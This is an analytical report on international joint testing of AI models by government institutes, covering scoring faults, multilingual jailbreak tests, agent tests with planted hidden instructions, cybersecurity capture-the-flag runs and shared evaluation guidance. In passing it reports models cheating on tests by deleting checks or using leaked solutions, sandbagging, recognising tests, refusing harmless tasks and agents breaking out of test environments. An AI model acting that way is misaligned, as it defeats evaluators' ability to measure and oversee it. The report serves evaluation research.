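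To find the cause, the teams shared their code and output logs and read the model's answers together. They found two differences in their software. One was in parsing, the step that extracts the final answer from the model's text. A program that accepts only a bare number, for example, may mark "42 apples" as wrong. The other was in the limit on output length. If the limit is too low, the model runs out of space while it is still reasoning and never gives its answer.

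After the corrections, Singapore's score was only 0.2 points below the American one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, about twice the standard error of the difference. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. The British team had apparently used different worked examples, which might also explain the gap.

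The correction reduced the model's measured error rate from 10.1 per cent to 3.8 per cent. Working alone, Singapore's testers might not have noticed the fault, because the original score of 89.9 per cent was plausible. They found it because two other teams had tested the same model and were willing to show their code.

The reading scores differed for another reason. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall, the share of the right answer that the model gave. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the right answer is "New York City" and the model answers "New York", precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and the F1 score is 0.8.

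The American team spent extra time improving its instructions for this test and had the model reason in steps. Its score was 9.4 points above the British score and 5.2 above Singapore's. No team made a mistake. The American score is closer to what a skilled user could get from the model, while the British score is closer to what someone would get by asking a simple question. Because the American team made both changes, the scores do not show how much each contributed.

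The teams considered reporting a range of scores from different set-ups instead of a single number. They also discussed registering each experiment's design before running it, and agreeing in advance how to report negative results. Registration would stop a team from trying ten prompts and publishing only the best score, but it would not settle how much effort the team should put into its prompts.

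Only the American team ran a third benchmark, MMMLU, in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The team had given the model examples of reasoning only in English, which may have widened the gap. The members later suggested that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

### The multilingual exercise

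The members took up that suggestion in their next exercise, whose results they first published on 10 February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. They wanted to know whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English will also refuse it in other languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as participants. The United States is the only Network member not listed.

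*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the testers took 699 English prompts from three public collections. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Members then translated them into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Some languages received only part of the set.

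Singapore ran the prompts on two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another language model labelled each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Human annotators then labelled the answers too, and their labels took precedence.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers to 85.1 per cent of the prompts and the other to 73.7 per cent. Vij and colleagues did not say which model was which. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

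The judge model was least reliable in some of the languages where testers most want to save human effort. Its ratings differed from the human annotators' on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin Chinese. Most often, the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge detected only the warning. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The tested model explained what the test would need and advised the user to consult a lawyer. The judge rated this answer acceptable, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the user.

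The disagreement in Japanese was larger than the typical gap between English and another language. If the testers had relied on the judge alone, they might have reported a difference in safety between languages that came only from the judge's mistakes. The human labels were also imperfect, because most languages had few annotators and some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

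Translation also raised a legal problem. Canada's annotators checked the Cantonese answers against Canadian law and found that complying with some prompts was no longer illegal. One prompt depended on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* being under copyright, but its Canadian copyright had expired in 2016, fifty years after the end of the year Eliot died. Copyright in the EU generally lasts seventy years after an author's death, so honest annotators in different countries could give the same answer opposite labels.

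Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin Chinese tests and Japan the Japanese ones, using the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups, to see whether the difference in set-up affected the results. Vij and colleagues list the EU as a participant but do not attribute any test runs to it, so it is unclear what the AI Office contributed.

### Agents, fraud and private data

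The AI Office had a larger part in the next exercise, which the Network published on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver. The exercise covered AI agents, models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists the same participants as in the multilingual exercise, so the United States was again absent.

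Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led those on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both sets of tests in detail and stresses that the aim was to study test methods more than the models.

For fraud and leaks, the testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One agent ran on a large model with closed weights and the other on a smaller model with public weights. The tools only simulated actions such as sending money, so a failure could not hurt anybody. The tasks came in three forms:

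- The user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport.
- The user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money.
- The user asked for something harmless that was easy to do unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

Annotators read each agent's whole record of reasoning, tool use and output, and counted partial completion of a harmful task as a failure.

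The larger model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged about 46 per cent. The smaller model averaged about 23 per cent. These rates are far below those in the multilingual exercise, where the highest was about 99 per cent. Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots, but warn that the models, tasks and subjects all differed between the exercises.

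The scoring rules are another reason for caution, because testers often also counted it as a failure when an agent refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. When tested in English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. A low pass rate can therefore mean that an agent is dangerous, refuses too readily or is incompetent. France's testers concluded that a single overall rate was extremely difficult to interpret and that testers should report results for each kind of task separately.

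Incompetence can also make an agent look safer. Canada's annotators found that the agents often completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi, because they had trouble with the translated tools. The annotators expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it.

In the pilot, the larger model passed 57.1 per cent of the tasks in English and the smaller one 24.4 per cent. With 156 tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so chance cannot reasonably explain the gap of almost 33 points. The larger model passed 47.4 per cent of the tasks in Farsi, 9.7 points below its English score. That gap could easily be chance, because it is less than twice its standard error and the testers ran each task only once.

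Two judge models also assessed the agents. On average they disagreed with the human annotators in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and in most languages they were too lenient. Some agents noticed that their surroundings were artificial. One made up an identity for an application for a US social security number, then cautioned people to use such simulations responsibly. If agents behave differently when they recognise a test, the results may not apply outside it.

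### The cybersecurity tests

The AI Office, the British institute and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the AI Office's part as a contribution of "deep technical expertise". Testers from the AI Office also helped analyse the agents' records, with colleagues from Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Korea. It is unclear which settings the AI Office tested itself.

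The three teams tested two models with public weights, which they called Model E and Model F. They used "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent must break into a program or decode a file to find a hidden string of text. The tasks came from two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, which has 79 mostly easier ones.

The teams first ran both benchmarks with the same settings to make sure their set-ups matched. The agents could run commands and Python programs, had ten attempts at each task, and could use up to 2.5 million tokens. The teams then changed one setting at a time: the token limit, the tools, the instructions or the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its next word.

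To separate the effects of these settings, they used HiBayES, a statistical model that the British institute had developed. It treats the result for each task as a number of successes in a number of attempts, allows for some tasks being harder than others, and estimates the effect of every setting at once. It also gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which matters because ten attempts at one hard task provide much less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks.

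The choice of benchmark affected the results most. In one comparison, with temperature at 1.0 and the standard instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5 per cent of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5 per cent on Cybench. Model F's rates were 56.5 and 8.2 per cent. A success rate reported without its benchmark would give an official little idea of what a model could do to a real network.

Changing the instructions had no clear effect, which is surprising given the pilot's reading test. An agent has many turns to recover from a bad start, so the wording of its first instructions may matter less. But the teams had time to compare only two alternatives with the standard instructions, and the uncertainty was wide, so the exercise gives little reason to think that instructions never matter. In one case, adding an example and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Model F's success rate on Intercode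 from 56.5 to 50.8 per cent.

Removing a tool had no clear effect on success either, because the agents found ways to work without it. Without the Python tool, for instance, they ran Python from the command line. But they used far more tokens, which a test that measures only success would miss.

#### Token limits and repeated attempts

A low token limit can make a model look weaker than it is. To find out where the limit mattered, the teams rescored high-limit runs as if the limit had been lower, counting a task as solved only if the agent had solved it within the lower limit.

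Neither model gained much beyond 1 million tokens. Model E used up its allowance in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts on Cybench, but solved almost no additional tasks when the teams doubled the limit to 5 million. The extra tokens didn't help because, according to the agents' records, Model E repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in 55 per cent of its attempts. Model F did this in less than 4 per cent of its attempts, but gave up much more often.

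The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so the next five added little precision. But on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. All 45 would count as solved if one success were enough, and Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider scoring tasks this way.

#### Temperature

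The published findings on temperature contradict each other. In their detailed analysis, Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F hardly changed. In their list of lessons, however, they write that Model F's accuracy fell and Model E was largely unaffected. The British institute's summary repeats the second version.

The detailed version is probably right, because it gives figures and an explanation. Model E's average score on Intercode was about 39 per cent lower at the highest temperature than at the lowest, although it tried more than twice as many different actions. Model F, unlike Model E, was restricted to the 64 most likely tokens at each step, which may have limited the effect of a higher temperature. The difference may therefore come from how the teams configured the models rather than from the models themselves.

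#### Faults in the test environment

Some failures had little to do with the models' abilities. In one Intercode task, four out of ten attempts failed because the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py". In another, both agents failed all ten times because they needed a file from the internet that their test environment could not reach, although a person could open it in an ordinary browser.

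A search for error messages found signs of such problems in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13 per cent of Model E's. The agents could still have solved many of these tasks another way, so these failures cannot all be attributed to the environment. But the faults probably made both models look less capable than they were, which in a test of dangerous abilities is a more serious error than making them look more capable.

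Seah and colleagues recommend three precautions for future tests:

- Try different settings on a few tasks before the full test, since the best settings differ between models.
- Set the token limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping.
- Check that every task can be solved in the test environment, and consider excluding those where faults repeatedly cause failure.

These are sensible precautions, but the evidence comes from two models that could solve few of the professional tasks. A more capable agent might make good use of 5 million tokens. The testers acknowledge this limit and the wide uncertainty in their results.

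### Whether the two bodies have tested the same model together

The published reports name the institutes that ran each set of tests.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | US institute | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Ran tests | Not among the testers |
| Multilingual, February 2025 | Singapore; Australia and Japan in one language each | Not listed | Listed, but no test runs reported |
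| Agents: fraud and leaks, July 2025 | Singapore; variations by France and South Korea | Not listed | Listed, but no test runs reported |
| Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 | United Kingdom, AI Office, Australia | Not listed | Ran tests |

Japan AISI's *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました*, a notice about the multilingual and agent exercises, gives the number of participating countries as ten, while the reports list nine participants. This leaves some doubt about whether the Americans were involved, though the figure of ten may be a count of all the Network's members. Even if the Americans did attend some discussions, no report lists them as running a test after the pilot.

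For the cybersecurity tests, however, the teams ran Cybench with software and agents that the US institute had written and published, as Seah and colleagues mention in a footnote. This is the closest the published exercises come to joint testing by the US institute and the AI Office. The AI Office took part in tests that relied on American code, but it had no American results to compare with its own. In the pilot, the teams had found the fault in Singapore's score by comparing results.

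It is unclear why the United States was missing. In November 2024 the Commerce Department had expected the pilot to lead to broader joint tests before the Paris summit. The administration changed three weeks before the results of the multilingual exercise appeared. The new administration may have withdrawn from the work, or the institute may have lacked the staff for it. The US institute still hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, and in February 2026 NIST said it would keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

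The members do not seem to have published another Network-wide exercise as of early December 2026. Singapore and South Korea ran a smaller one by themselves to follow up a result from the agent exercise. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (June 2026), they tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, when nobody is attacking them. They looked for five kinds of failure, including not recognising that a password is sensitive and not distinguishing colleagues from outsiders. The two institutes refer to the July 2025 exercise as the Network's last on agents.

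The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026, with the United States and the EU still members. By then it had finished its first guidance on good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes plans for more guidance, particularly on testing agents, but does not mention another joint test.

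## Shared written methods and whether one test can serve both sides

The guidance the Network finished in July 2026 is the closest thing the US institute and the AI Office have to a shared written method for testing AI models. It covers one common kind of test, in which software scores the answers. An evaluator who follows it carefully can produce results that both bodies understand, but the AI Office would need more information to judge whether a company had complied with the AI Act.

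### From San Diego to Seoul

The members prepared for the guidance at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, which CAISI hosted alongside NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. CAISI also invited people from industry and other technical organisations. Together they looked for testing practices they already agreed on and listed the questions they could not yet answer.

The Network took its present name the same month and narrowed its purpose, which had included finding ways to reduce safety risks. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which the British institute published in February 2026, describes the new purpose as strengthening the science that underpins evaluation. It is unclear who proposed the change, but it suited the American administration, which had removed "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier.

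On 13 February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls a preliminary consensus. They agreed that evaluators should:

- state the purpose of a test before running it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- decide whether to measure a model's best performance or what ordinary users would get
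- check for faults, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately in the report
- make the main findings understandable to people who are not specialists
- estimate the uncertainty of the results and make the test resemble real use
- consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures

Some of these points match lessons from the joint exercises, such as the need to state how hard evaluators tried to improve a model's performance.

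The members also left five questions open. One was whether an evaluator needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. The other four were what to test first when money is short, which details to keep secret, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

Individual members have since published answers. According to UK AISI, France's institute advises evaluators to start with the decision that the results will inform, and to run light tests before deciding whether to go deeper. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, and Canada's wrote about what to disclose. The Canadian post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, comes from the country's innovation department, ISED, and refers to a post by the AI Office's safety unit on the risks that an evaluation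 addresses.

The British institute, which is coordinating the Network in 2026, had promised more detailed guidance later in the year. The members completed it in time for their July meeting in Seoul. It appears in the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), on a page dated 24 July.

### CAISI's draft and the Network's document

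CAISI had published its own draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026, between the San Diego meeting and the announcement of the consensus. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI systems. The draft covers automated benchmark tests. CAISI drew partly on its experience of testing advanced models with American developers. It accepted comments until 31 March but does not seem to have published a final version by early December.

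The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote *Best Practice* for a narrower audience of third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. The members assumed that these evaluators would use existing tests, and began with automated ones because new evaluators will probably run those first.

The members left out tests of agents, safeguards, tendencies and uplift. The document therefore offers little help to an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent will break out of its test environment, as some did in summer 2026. The members say many of the same practices apply to agents, but that agents raise further problems, such as how to design the software around them.

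### Setting an objective and choosing tests

The evaluator first decides what the test is for, such as comparing two models or judging the risk that criminals will use a model for hacking. The evaluator then defines the "construct", the ability the test is meant to measure. "Good at hacking" is too vague, because it covers finding a flaw, writing a program that exploits it and avoiding detection. The members advise measuring these skills separately, since a model may be good at one and poor at another.

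The evaluator then has to show that the tasks measure the chosen ability. A multiple-choice exam on computer security, for example, may instead measure how well a model remembers textbooks. The members recommend explaining how the tasks relate to real uses, comparing the test with similar ones and, where useful, finding out how well people do on it.

Most evaluators will look for suitable tasks in public benchmarks. They should read some of the tasks and check that the benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard for the models. They should also consider contamination, which happens when a model has seen the questions or answers during training. Keeping part of a benchmark private reduces this risk.

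A benchmark with few tasks can reliably detect only large differences between models. The members recommend a power analysis, which calculates how many tasks are needed to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose two models each succeed about half the time, and an evaluator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the models' results are independent, the evaluator needs about 390 tasks. With the 40 tasks in the Cybench hacking benchmark, the difference would have to be about 31 points.

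Evaluators should also decide deliberately whether to automate scoring. The members warn that automation can lead evaluators to favour abilities that a machine can score easily over those they care about. They recommend comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. In the Network's multilingual exercise, human annotators had found harmful answers that the automatic judge missed.

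### Running the test

The members set out three principles for designing a test: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should be controlled. They took these from CAISI's draft, which has a fourth principle, performance optimisation. The Network calls this capability elicitation and covers it in a separate section.

To make results comparable, the members want evaluators to score every model's answers by the same rules. But they accept that the instructions may need to differ, because wording that suits one model may confuse another. Evaluators should find good instructions for each model if they want to know how well it can perform, and use the same instructions for all models if they want to know how they respond to that particular set.

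Elicitation means adjusting instructions, settings and computing power until the model performs at the level relevant to the purpose of the test. It can produce misleadingly high scores. Suppose an evaluator tries ten sets of instructions on 25 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50 per cent with every set. Each score has a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will average about 65 per cent, so an evaluator who reports only that score will overstate the model's ability by about 15 points on average.

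To prevent this, the members advise dividing the tasks into three separate sets. The evaluator explores with two to five tasks, tunes the instructions and settings on 70 to 80 per cent, and keeps the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score.

This leaves very few tasks for the final score if the benchmark is small. With Cybench's 40 tasks, the final set would contain 8 to 12. At a success rate of 50 per cent, ten tasks give a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The members call their percentages a rule of thumb and say that evaluators with very many tasks can use a smaller share for tuning, but they do not explain what to do with a benchmark as small as Cybench.

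Evaluators should record the temperature, how much the model reasons before answering, whether its safeguards are on, and which company runs the model for them. Two companies can run the same public weights differently. For instance, one may store the numbers less precisely to save memory, which may make the model perform worse. Comparing early results with the developer's published scores can reveal this problem.

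The members recommend running a few tasks first, keeping complete logs and labelling each version of the test, so that an evaluator can trace a result to the code that produced it. They also warn that models sometimes cheat, for example by searching for the answers online, deleting a check they are failing or finding a solution file left in the test environment. They suggest cutting off internet access except for tests that need it, such as one task in the 2025 cybersecurity exercise.

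Evaluators should also report any remarks that suggest a model has recognised a test, though a model may recognise one without saying so. The members describe measuring this unspoken awareness as an open line of research.

### Uncertainty and reporting

The Network's document is weakest on the analysis of results. The members ask evaluators to report uncertainty, for example as standard errors or confidence intervals, but only in one short point in the section on debugging. They left out the interpretation of results and spread their advice on what to report over the other stages.

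One of the three parts of CAISI's draft is about analysis and reporting. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), this part covers statistical analysis, sharing data and limiting claims to what the evidence supports. CAISI suggests that evaluators consider publishing the result for each task as well as the average, and describes publishing transcripts as an emerging practice.

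NIST's separate report on statistics, AI 800-3, distinguishes two measures of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the evaluator has only a sample of that population.

The Canadian post, which is consistent with both CAISI's draft and the Network's document, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its score runs from 74 to 89 per cent. ISED points out that the interval for a model with 87 correct answers would overlap with this one, so the second model may not be better. Overlap is only a rough guide, since intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. ISED's conclusion is right here because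 the gap of 4 points is smaller than its standard error of about 5.

### How much of the shared method is American

NIST wrote in February that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft. The July document supports this claim. The members refer to the draft about ten times and follow the draft's sequence from setting objectives to debugging. The Canadian institute also directs evaluators to CAISI's report template.

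Other members contributed too. Much of the advice on elicitation, including the three sets of tasks, draws on work by the British institute, and a guide from Singapore has more on scoring. The European contribution is harder to see. The members mention the Code of Practice in a footnote and refer once to a paper that AI Office staff helped write. They may have borrowed so much from CAISI because it had already written a detailed draft on the same subject.

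Both texts also omit reliability, which the Princeton researchers had asked CAISI to add to its principles. They had tested 14 advanced models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. Two agents can each succeed in 70 per cent of their attempts even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it cannot predict which tasks the second will fail.

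The Network recommends several attempts at each task to reduce uncertainty, not to measure reliability. Reliability matters more to a business that wants to use an agent without supervision than it does in tests of dangerous abilities, where an attacker may need only one success.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code's technical rules for evaluations are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The full assessment that a company makes before putting a model on the market must follow the rules in the Code's Appendix 3, but the lighter checks it makes throughout the model's life do not have to. The Code gives automated evaluations as an example of a lighter check, so the Network wrote its first guidance on a kind of test for which the Code sometimes sets few technical requirements. Companies can also use benchmarks and question sets in a full assessment, but then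 Appendix 3 applies.

Under Appendix 3, an evaluation must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are accurate for the test setting and free of flaws in method. External validity means that the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside that setting. The Code's examples of good evidence include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions and close reading of the model's outputs.

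The company must also try hard to bring out the model's full ability. Its evaluators must match the skill and effort of the people who might misuse the model, and give it tools like those it will have in real products. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

The table compares these rules with the Network's guidance.

| Subject | Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Network's document |
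|---|---|---|
| Validity | Required both within the test and as a guide to behaviour outside it | Recommended, with a reference to the Code |
| Reproducibility | Required | Keep logs, settings and code versions |
| Eliciting ability | State-of-the-art methods that match likely attackers and expected uses | Enough for the purpose of the test, with separate tasks for tuning and scoring |
| Hidden ability | Minimise the risk that the model deceives evaluators | Report signs that the model recognises a test |
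| Safeguards | Test whether they work, including under attack | Record whether they are on; testing them is out of scope |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | No minimum |
| Access | Includes the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, data on the model's internal workings | No minimum |
| Staff | Technical skill and knowledge of the risk, such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience | No stated qualifications |
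| Computing | Enough for long runs and repeated tests | Balance the number of tasks and attempts against the budget |

The two documents are more alike on how to measure than on the resources evaluators need. A small company with two weeks and the public version of a model could follow the Network's guidance and still fall well short of Appendix 3.

Differences in vocabulary could also mislead companies. The Code requires evaluations to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond "best practice". The Network calls its guidance best practice, so a company that follows only this guidance may not meet the Code's standard. The terms do not correspond exactly, however, because the Code's "best practice" means what developers of the most advanced models accept, whereas the Network's members are governments.

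The Code mentions the Network by its old name. When companies identify the risks of a model, they must consider relevant information from the Network if the AI Office has endorsed it for this purpose. The provision concerns risks, not test methods, but it lets the AI Office bring some of the Network's work into European supervision.

### One cybersecurity test for both bodies

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can write working attacks on faulty software. In each of 200 tasks, the model reads the code of a small program with a known flaw and writes an input meant to make the program reveal a secret. A script then runs the program on that input in isolation and checks whether the secret was revealed. The model has no tools, so this is the kind of automated test that the Network's guidance covers.

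The evaluator uses 4 tasks for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final score. The model attempts each of the 50 final tasks ten times. It succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts and solves 29 of the tasks (58 per cent) at least once.

The uncertainty of the 30 per cent depends on which of NIST's two measures the evaluator wants. Suppose success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 35 points. For benchmark accuracy, only the variation between attempts at the same task matters, and the standard error is about 1.4 points. For generalized accuracy, the choice of tasks also matters, so the standard error is 35 divided by the square root of 50, or about 5 points. This gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 20 to 40 per cent. An evaluator who used the smaller standard error for claims about similar programs in general would seem far more certain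 than the test justifies.

Taken together, CAISI's draft, the Network's document and the Canadian post suggest that a report for both bodies should contain:

- the purpose of the test and the ability it measures, with a warning that it does not cover attacks on live networks
- the model version, the company that ran it and whether its safeguards were on
- the instructions, temperature, amount of reasoning and number of attempts
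- where the tasks came from, how the evaluator divided them and whether the model might have seen them in training
- the scoring script and the results of any human checks
- both success rates, their uncertainty and the results for each task
- transcripts, or a summary if the details would help attackers, with any refusals, cheating or remarks about being tested
- any financial or other links between the evaluator and the developer

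The US institute could use this information to repeat the test or compare the score with those of other models it had tested. It could not tell from the report alone whether the model was a "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409, because the threshold is classified.

For a full assessment under the Code, the AI Office would need more from the company:

- evidence that evaluators tried as hard as a likely attacker, which would probably mean giving the model tools and retraining it to stop refusing
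- tests of the safeguards under attack
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and more if the office asks
- a description of the access and resources that the evaluators had
- an independent evaluator's report, if available, or the company's reasons for not using one
- the company's argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, including its safety margin

Most of this additional material concerns the company's decisions and how thoroughly it looked for danger, so a better hacking benchmark would not provide it. The shared test could still save work, because the company could include the results in its report to the AI Office without running the test again.

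### How much testing is enough

Meeting the Code's requirements can be expensive, and the AI Office has to decide how much testing it can reasonably expect. Nine of its staff and two from the Joint Research Centre helped write a paper on this question, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science* in February 2026. Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026) explains that the staff wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit the office. The paper came out of a workshop the office organised in April 2025.

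The authors apply proportionality, a principle of EU law that limits the burdens public authorities may impose. They turn its three legal steps into questions about a test:

- Suitability: does the test provide enough information about a specific risk?
- Necessity: would a less demanding or less intrusive test provide comparable information?
- Balancing: is the information worth the burden?

In the cybersecurity example, suppose one test requires a copy of the model's weights while another requires only remote access to a version without safeguards. If both measure the model's hacking ability equally well, remote access better meets the requirement of necessity. If the test with the weights reveals much more, the office has to decide whether the additional information justifies the cost to the company and the risk of theft.

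To make such comparisons possible, the paper recommends that researchers who develop tests document how informative and burdensome each test is. This would also help the US institute choose tests on a small budget. But the cost-control principle in CAISI's draft and the Network's document mainly concerns the evaluator's own budget, whereas proportionality also protects the company that has to provide the model.

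The hardest step is weighing the burden of a test against the value of its results. Evaluators can count days, staff and computing costs, but they have no common unit for the value of learning that a model is slightly better at hacking than expected. Two officials could agree on everything a test measured and still disagree about whether the company should have had to run it.

### Formal standards

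The Network's guidance and CAISI's draft are both voluntary, and neither is a formal standard. International standards come from bodies such as ISO and the IEC, which often work together on technology. Their vocabulary already appears in American guidance. According to Princeton University, CAISI's draft defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances, a definition adapted from an ISO/IEC document on trustworthiness.

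NIST has also been preparing a text on how to test and evaluate AI, which it calls a "zero draft" because it is meant as a starting point for standards bodies. In 2025 NIST published a detailed outline and asked for comments by 12 September. It wanted the text to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing, and to help organisations choose suitable methods for particular systems. In the outline, NIST notes that some characteristics are testable in theory but too difficult to test in practice. The planned text covers AI in general, so it would probably be less specific about advanced models than the Network's document.

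A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing standards to support the AI Act. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, notes that these standards are mainly for the Act's high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment, and not for general-purpose models. The standards bodies had adopted special measures to speed up the work and were aiming to publish by late 2026. Companies rely on the Code for general-purpose models in the meantime. Under the Code, signatories may be able to use international standards that cover its provisions, so an ISO/IEC standard on model evaluation could eventually serve both sides.

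Others have proposed quicker solutions. Researchers at the think tank RAND suggested an EU task force on evaluation standards. It would aim for the Code's three qualities and a fourth, portability, so that evaluators and regulators elsewhere could use the results. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, access and transparency. It could help both bodies judge the evaluators who ran a test, but they would still have to agree on the test itself.

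### Lower costs and the question of acceptable risk

The main economic argument for common methods is that companies could test once and report to several governments. Christoph argues that regulators should standardise how companies report results and let evaluators use different methods. A company would write one summary listing the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the dangers covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read it and apply its own threshold without ordering another test. If every government had its own template, the company might have to prepare five different packages.

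The argument for a common reporting format is reasonable because evaluators already have to record most of the same details to repeat their own tests. The format would also leave room for different methods, which may reveal risks that a single method misses. The Canadian institute adds that an overly rigid format could encourage developers to work towards a good report instead of a safe model.

A common format for safety reports may save less between the United States and the EU than Christoph's argument implies. The US institute does not require companies to file a safety report, so there is no American report for the European one to replace. A common format would save more in countries that require such reports or plan to. American developers could still avoid repeating tests, and evaluators could sell the same service in both markets.

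Christoph also wants compliance with EU rules to become so cheap and convenient that companies adopt them worldwide, even where governments do not. This might appeal to the AI Office, but it could make US officials suspicious of common methods, since the US institute is meant to resist burdensome foreign rules. They might more readily accept a reporting format from the Network or ISO than one from the Commission.

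Even if everyone accepted a shared format, someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. European Commission rules under the Code leave much of this decision to the companies. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, based on what a model can do, and must explain why they keep the risk acceptable. Suppose one company sets a tier at solving 50 per cent of the tasks in the cybersecurity example and another sets it at 70 per cent. The model in that example, which solved 58 per cent, would reach the first company's tier but not the second's. The AI Office could question either company's reasoning, but it could not use the test to determine which tier was right.

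The two governments may also reach different conclusions from the same score. American officials may accept a model's hacking ability because it helps companies find and repair flaws in their own software, while European officials may worry more about hospitals and small firms that cannot repair their systems quickly. The 2022 Joint Roadmap allowed for this by keeping common metrics separate from each side's regulation. With a common method, officials could at least tell whether they disagreed about the model's abilities or about how much risk to accept.

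## What information and access can cross the Atlantic

The US institute and the AI Office can read each other's general methods, because both publish guidance or help write it through the Network. To compare what they know about a particular model, they would have to share test questions, results or access to the model. In 2026 the White House told the US institute to stop publishing its model assessments, and the EU spent months negotiating for access to the most advanced American models.

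### Methods, questions, results and access

Whoever writes a test method can usually publish it, and US export rules generally exempt what is already public. Detailed methods carry more risk. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, written to help the two institutes decide what to share with the Network, Thurnherr (2025) points out that an attacker could use the same techniques evaluators use to bring out a model's dangerous abilities.

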